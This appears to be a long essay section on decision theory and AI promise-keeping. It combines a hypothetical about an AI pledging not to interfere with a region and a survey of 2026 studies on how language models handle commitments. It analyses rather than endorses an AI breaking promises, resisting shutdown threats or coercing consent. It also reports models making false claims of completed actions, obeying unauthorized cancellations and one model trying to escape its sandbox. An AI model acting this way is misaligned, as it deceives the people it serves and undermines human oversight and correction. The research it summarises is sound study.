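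Suppose that in its fifth year the AI re-examines its old records and finds that people would have accepted 85% of AIs that planned to break the promise, not 30% as it had thought. At the early estimate of a 2% chance of insect suffering, breaking the promise was worth 0.85 × 160, or 136, against 90 for keeping it. The AI has observed nothing new, because the correct figure already followed from its records. If it is allowed to correct the mistake, it will interfere as soon as it finds that the insects suffer; otherwise, it will keep its promise because of an error it knows it made.

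Demski and colleagues think an agent should not be bound to its earliest beliefs about such matters, because an agent that has barely begun to think can believe almost anything. They want it to behave as if it had learned from its calculations unless it has a good reason not to. Nobody yet knows how to specify this. A UDT policy responds to observations, but thinking for longer changes an agent's beliefs without any definite observation. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's full list of beliefs as the observation. In the framework they start from, however, a description of that list is far larger than any statement the agent has beliefs about. *Open problem* poses the problem of finding a prior that includes only a fixed set of logical facts and still gives sensible answers about what would follow if a calculation had come out differently.

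Until somebody solves this problem, a real AI that wants to be updateless has to decide when to stop calculating and fix its policy. If it waits, it will make fewer mistakes, but it can weaken its position relative to others who are fixing their own policies.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose purely by consequences want to commit as early as they can, and that the results can be disastrous. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

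An AI can lose such a race by thinking too much. Once it works out that its rival will not give way, its best response looks like giving way, and a rival that expects this has every reason to stand firm. So each AI has a reason to commit before thinking carefully about the other.

Updatelessness would solve only part of the problem, though some people expect it to solve the whole. An updateless agent does not need to rush, because it can act later as a wiser version of its past self would have wanted. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that this would prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that had overlooked a fair compromise. But two updateless agents will each refuse to let their own demand depend on the other's, so they are still playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Suppose a driver who swerves loses 1 whatever the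 other driver does, and each driver loses 10 in a crash. A driver should then go straight if she thinks the other is less than 10% likely to do so. If two AIs each put that chance at 5%, both go straight and crash, although each followed the best policy by its own prior. The region could suffer badly if two AIs had each committed, before they met, to controlling the same stretch of sea beside it.

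A common answer is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units and an even split is fair. If one demands 80, the other agrees with a probability just under 5/8, so the first can expect slightly less than the 50 it would get from a fair demand. This works well against an opponent that adjusts its demand to the response it expects. According to the same essay, it does not stop an opponent that has already committed to 80 because it believes most others will give in. The two sides may also disagree about what is fair.

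Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested softening such disagreements by having each side make a series of offers, each a little worse for both, until the two meet. The essay objects that an AI with bad aims may refuse to take part. If it expects a friendly AI to back down anyway, it will not want a procedure that makes conflict less harmful, because that would encourage the friendly AI to ask for more.

### Keeping a promise to leave very little alone

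The AI and the region's people also have to bargain over the size of the protected domain. Suppose full self-government is worth 100 units to the people, and refusing the deal leaves them with 10. Before talks begin, the AI binds itself to make one offer, worth 11, and not to change it, whatever the people say. They vote to accept because 11 is more than 10, and the AI may then keep its word for a thousand years.

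An updateless AI would do this if, under its prior, the people would probably accept. The reasoning that makes the AI reliable after the handover also leads it to bargain hard beforehand. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same problem, since a driver who knows that the hitchhiker will pay could ask for nearly as much as the hitchhiker's life is worth to him.

A welfare maximizer would try to limit the domain to matters where it expects interference to improve welfare least. For example, it might let the region decide its flag, festivals and street names, but keep control of the farms and hospitals.

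The people could try to commit first to rejecting anything worth less than 50. This is hard for a large population that decides by voting, because the AI may predict that most voters will accept 11 in the end. The AI can probably also predict the people much more easily than they can predict it. They would do better to set minimum terms in a constitution that they can't change quickly, or to negotiate while another AI is offering them something better.

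### Promises made under threat

Suppose the people control the AI's power supply during the talks and say they will destroy the AI unless it promises not to interfere. If the AI is known to keep promises made under threat, it will be threatened more often, because threats work. Its best policy may therefore be to refuse, as the UDT agent refused the blackmailer who held its source code. If the people cannot predict what the AI will do, its best policy may be to promise and then break its word. In both cases, the people gain little by threatening it.

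But the people may not be threatening the AI. If they would shut down any powerful AI they could not trust, regardless of how they expected it to reply, they are protecting themselves, and the AI does better to make a promise and keep it. They are making a threat if they would rather leave the AI running and would destroy it only to influence what it does. People in either case might use the same words, so an AI could mistake self-protection for a threat. It might then refuse a reasonable offer and be destroyed, or break a promise that people had fairly relied on.

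An AI could also use a rule of refusing unfair bargains as an excuse for breaking this promise. A welfare maximizer might decide that the region's officials had held up a benefit to the whole world to keep their power over sick people. It can object during the talks, and refusing may get it better terms. But if it accepts the terms and then rejects them as unfair after the handover, it is breaking its promise, and people who foresee this will not trust its promises.

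The AI could also make the threat itself, by telling the people that it will stop supplying medicine unless they consent. The theory doesn't require the people to consent freely. An updateless AI might keep a promise they accepted under this threat as reliably as any other, because it still gains its powers only if they accept.

### Should people make such agreements early?

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers whether people should make binding agreements before the world is transformed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It argues that some good deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain, just as homeowners can insure a house against fire only before it burns down. Most people who discuss the question would rather wait until everyone knows more.

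In its main example, either the United States or China will come to dominate, leaving the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both are averse to risk, so each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. If the United States has probability $p$ of winning, it would accept a guaranteed $10^{4p}$ units in place of the gamble, and China would accept $10^{4(1-p)}$. The gain from a deal is whatever remains after both have received these amounts:

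$$S(p)=10{,}000-10^{4p}-10^{4(1-p)}.$$

At even odds, each side would settle for 100 units, so 98% of the total is left to share. When one side has a 90% chance of winning, 60% is left, and at 99%, only 8.8% is left. Forethought also shows that waiting reduces the expected gain whatever the odds are now. This is because neither side can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, and a shift towards even odds would add less to the gain than an equal shift away from them would subtract.

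A welfare maximizer would be a harder partner than China or the United States because it is not averse to risk. Twice the resources can produce roughly twice the welfare, so it values a probability $p$ of winning at about $10{,}000p$ units. If an AI of this kind replaces one power in the example and cautious humans replace the other, then at even odds the humans would accept as little as 100 units and the AI would insist on about 5,000. They could agree on any split that gives each side at least its minimum, and the gain from a deal is 49% of the total. The gain falls to 10% when the AI has a 90% chance of winning and to 1% when it has a 99% chance, so the humans should make a deal before the AI is nearly certain that it can win without one.

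Forethought also describes deals about moral questions. Ava and Ben each have 50 units, and both think there is a 10% chance that a certain theory of total welfare is correct. Ava believes that resources do a hundred times more good if the theory is correct, while Ben values them equally either way. He agrees to give her all his units if the theory proves correct, in return for 6 of hers if it does not. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, and the good she expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. An AI they both trusted could decide whether the theory was correct.

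The region could use a deal like this to prepare for the discovery about insects. While the question is open, the people could agree to close the farms if an independent arbiter finds that the insects suffer, and the AI could agree to widen the protected domain if the arbiter finds that they do not. A discovery would then trigger a term of the agreement instead of tempting the AI to break it. Once everyone knows that the insects suffer, the region has no reason to sign. The two sides also cannot make such a deal about a possibility that neither has thought of, like the miserable programs in the power grid.

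Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people will make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. The region's people could make a similar mistake if they gave up their claim to everything beyond their borders before they understood what it was worth.

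Forethought suggests several safeguards. A cap could stop anyone from committing more than, say, 10% of their future resources. An adjudicator could cancel deals that were foolish given what people could have known when they made them, but not deals that merely turned out badly. The parties could also renegotiate in stages. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, allowed for a review after 30 years. With such safeguards, Forethought leans towards allowing some early deals. It considers power-sharing deals between great powers the most promising, but also the hardest to achieve. A country that became confident of winning outright would be strongly tempted to abandon the agreement, much as the AI is tempted after the handover.

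Some of these safeguards could harm the region. A very persuasive AI might convince an adjudicator that its promise had been foolish from the start, so the region's people would want a clause that only they could invoke. Forethought notes that when parties renegotiate, the new terms favour whoever has become stronger. After an irrevocable handover, the AI will be the stronger party, so the people would be better off with a promise that never comes up for renewal.

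## Do present AI systems reason or keep promises this way?

Today, a non-interference promise would have to come from a large language model, a program trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its developers do not program it to follow CDT, EDT or UDT. Its responses to predictors and promises result from its training and may be inconsistent. A model trained on the arguments can explain why the hitchhiker should pay and still break its own promises, so researchers have to measure its answers and its conduct separately.

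### Answers to decision puzzles

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues reported that models that reasoned better about Newcomb-like problems were more likely to take one box. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, models that scored higher on general tests of ability were also more likely to take one box.

Oesterheld has since written most of the questions in DTBench, a benchmark from Redwood Research. Epoch AI counts 407 questions with a correct answer, on which guessing scores 40%, and 130 that ask for the model's own view and have no correct answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the questions with a correct answer right. The best models therefore understand these problems well, though this doesn't show what they would do in one.

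*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models leaned further towards EDT on the questions about views. That would not reassure the region's people, because an EDT agent does not pay the hitchhiker's driver. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on the model, suggests that the trend may really be towards something like FDT, and says that Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked. The benchmark can't settle this because, as its makers explain in the comments, EDT and FDT agree on almost every question. The few exceptions include Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. The makers tentatively plan to add questions that measure updatelessness separately.

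Cooper, who checked the benchmark's answers, counted 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. On 13 of them, the updateless theories give the same answer as EDT, so updateless reasoning would not explain the model's departure from EDT. Ordinary EDT and the updateless theories give different answers on only two. The count leaves out 16 questions that also test something else. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. Asked whether the assistant must warn the user, Opus 4.7 said no all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily give it too.

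*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test from early 2026. All seven models tested (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) took one box in Newcomb's problem. When the tester reduced the $1,000,000 to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. The post treats switching as a sign that a model was not reasoning from principle, but this seems wrong. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth about $991 and taking both about $1,010, so CDT, EDT and UDT all recommend taking both. One box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok calculated both values correctly and still took one box, perhaps because it had learned that answer from discussions of the original problem. The tester did not try Parfit's hitchhiker.

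### Choices in a game with a similar opponent

Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices rather than their views. Nine models played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma against another AI after reading a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the two were. Each model played ten times at each score. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

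Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.

The models' written reasoning explains some of this. Many assumed that the other player would make the same choice with a probability equal to the score, and would otherwise defect. Suppose, for example, that both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone cooperator gets nothing. At a score of 80%, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, for cooperating and 1 for defecting. This is EDT reasoning, and the models mostly used it to get more for themselves, with little mention of the total for both players. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a CDT agent, treating the other player's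 choice as something it could not affect.

But the models did not follow either theory consistently. Some cooperated much less when the instructions described how different the players were instead of how similar. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

None of these tests compared a model's stated view with the same model's choices. Across related versions, views and choices roughly match for Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, which take one box and cooperate with a similar enough opponent. They seem to differ for OpenAI's models, since ChatGPT 5.2 took one box and GPT 5.4 mini defected against an exact match. Even a perfect match would be little evidence that a model keeps promises, since an agent can cooperate with its twin and still not pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

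### Breaking a promise for gain

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model could gain directly by going back on an announcement. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played six games in groups of three to five. In one game, players put tokens into a pool that is multiplied and shared out, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player gains by holding back. The model read every player's public announcement, including one in its own name, and then chose its action in private.

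On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. In games with only two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by departing. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated how far the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures acknowledged a broken promise. For most of the nine models, GPT-5.1 usually found no acknowledgement. These models seem to have looked for the best payoff without treating the announcement as a reason for acting.

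However, the experimenters wrote the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had made themselves. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break its own. That may be true, but people often feel less bound by promises that someone else wrote for them, and a model trained on human writing might respond the same way.

Some of the departures also did no harm. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone suffers unless someone makes a sacrifice. A player who backs out when another has also volunteered avoids the sacrifice without hurting the group, so a welfare maximizer would back out too.

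A UDT agent might also break its word in these games, because the other players saw its announcement but had no forecast of its action. A better test of updateless reasoning would put the model in the hitchhiker's position by letting the other players predict its action with known accuracy and decide, before it acts, whether to cooperate.

### Promises that a system cannot carry out

A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way of doing so, because it runs only when the user writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (*Empty Commitments*, October 2026) call this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the system's tools or setup can carry out. The system may lack the right tool, it may not be running when the time comes, or the promise may depend on a person it cannot instruct. They also counted two related failures: claiming to have set a reminder without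 doing so, and promising a reminder that the system could set but never using the tool that sets it.

The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and remembering a preference. They tested four small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on these requests in five setups. One setup had no tools, another had only basic ones such as a clock, and the other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass work to human staff. Some versions also included a description of what the model could and could not do between messages.

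With no tools and no such explanation, 45.9% of replies failed. Most of these failures were empty commitments, and the rest were false claims to have done something. The rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. With a scheduler, the overall rate fell to 14.8%. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of cases without tools, because it usually said that it could not do what the user wanted.

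The exact figures should be read with some caution. The researchers wrote about half of the requests themselves, and the small models failed more often on those. The automatic checker also flagged some replies that human annotators considered acceptable. If every such disagreement is resolved in the models' favour, the 45.9% falls to 31.5%. The checker was GPT-6.1 Sol, so it graded its own replies.

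Tang and colleagues tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Extra refusals of requests the scheduler could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| State the facts about what the system can do | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
| Instruct it to use the tool or say no | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Check each reply and rewrite the bad ones | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

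Rewriting worked best, but it made replies more honest without making the model set any more reminders.

A language model's promise to leave a region alone for a thousand years would probably be empty too, because later copies would have no record of it unless the operator stored it and showed it to each of them. This also matters for the proposal to rely on an honest AI that can bind itself. Such an AI has to predict which commitments it can keep, and the small models often could not predict whether they would be running the next morning.

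### Who can call off a promise

Even if a system can keep its promise, someone may persuade it that the promise no longer applies. Wei, Shen and colleagues tested this in a simulated office chat in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (October 2026). Alice asks an AI assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and it agrees. Later, someone tells it not to bother. Only Alice, a person she has named to decide for her, or someone authorized by the operator's policy can release the assistant from its promise. Being Alice's colleague or manager is not enough.

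Wei and colleagues varied who spoke, whether they spoke directly or dropped a hint, how long the assistant had to wait, and whether its instructions said who could cancel. This gave 1,440 episodes, of which they report results for 1,080. An assistant can make two opposite mistakes. It can drop the promise on the word of someone with no right to cancel it, or carry it out after Alice has cancelled. Without a stated policy, the six models did as follows:

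| Model | Dropped though nobody cancelled | Dropped without asking, on the word of someone with no right to cancel | Carried out after a valid cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 67% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 58% | 21% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 0% |

The first column matters because an assistant may forget a promise. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when the wrong person had, so it was probably not obeying anyone. Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation, then lost track of it and booked the room anyway. The larger Qwen3.8-27B kept track of the conversation but accepted cancellations from almost anybody. When a colleague told it directly to cancel, it dropped the promise 89% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 83% of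 the time, although it usually checked with Alice if the colleague only hinted at cancelling.

A paragraph stating who may cancel a promise made the two strongest models much less likely to drop one when the wrong person told them to. The rate fell from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 1% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The paragraph helped much less with the models that lost track of cancellations, and GPT-6 Luna carried out cancelled promises more often with it than without it.

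Giving a model a note of who was owed the promise also reduced unauthorized cancellations. But some models became more likely to act after Alice had cancelled, because the note still listed the promise as open. Adding the cancellation to the note helped most of them. When the models kept their own records, four of the five tested almost stopped carrying out cancelled promises. Without the policy, though, they often recorded a cancellation from someone who had no right to make it. With both the records and the policy, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases correctly, up from 49% with the policy alone.

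The most worrying result for the region comes from episodes in which Alice cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead after all. Without a policy, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of cases, while GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed in 8%. An AI with the same weakness might enter the region because a neighbouring government said the people there no longer minded. When a colleague said that Alice had cancelled, four of the models checked with her in at most 10% of cases. The policy raised that rate to at least 49% for every model.

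Unlike the region's promises, the office promises were to do something, so an assistant that forgot one did nothing. An AI that forgot a promise not to interfere would lose its reason to hold back.

### From these tests to an irrevocable handover

A stronger model may still fail to respect limits. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a more capable model than Opus 4.7, met an obstacle to its task and kept trying to break out of the closed environment it was running in. This is evidence about whether a system respects its limits, but it does not show which decision theory, if any, the system follows.

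More capable models will not necessarily be better at keeping promises. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the small models in both October studies, but Qwen3.8-27B mostly replaced the smaller Qwen model's mistake with the opposite one. Similarly, when the small models were allowed to reason before acting, they carried out fewer cancelled promises but dropped more promises when people with no right to cancel them tried to do so.

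In all these experiments, humans could also still correct the model, retrain it or switch it off. Under those conditions, an updateless AI that meant to keep its promise would behave well, but so would a CDT agent that expected to lose its powers if it misbehaved, and so might a model that had merely learned how a polite assistant talks. These systems would behave differently from one another only after humans could no longer respond. By then, a far more capable successor might be in charge, and the tested model would have had no way to bind it.

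Testers could tell a model that it has irrevocable powers and watch what it does in a simulation. A very capable model might realize the powers were not real, and would then have the usual reasons to behave well. If the model believed the story, the test would show how it acts, but not how a much more capable model would act after years of running the world's hospitals and power stations.
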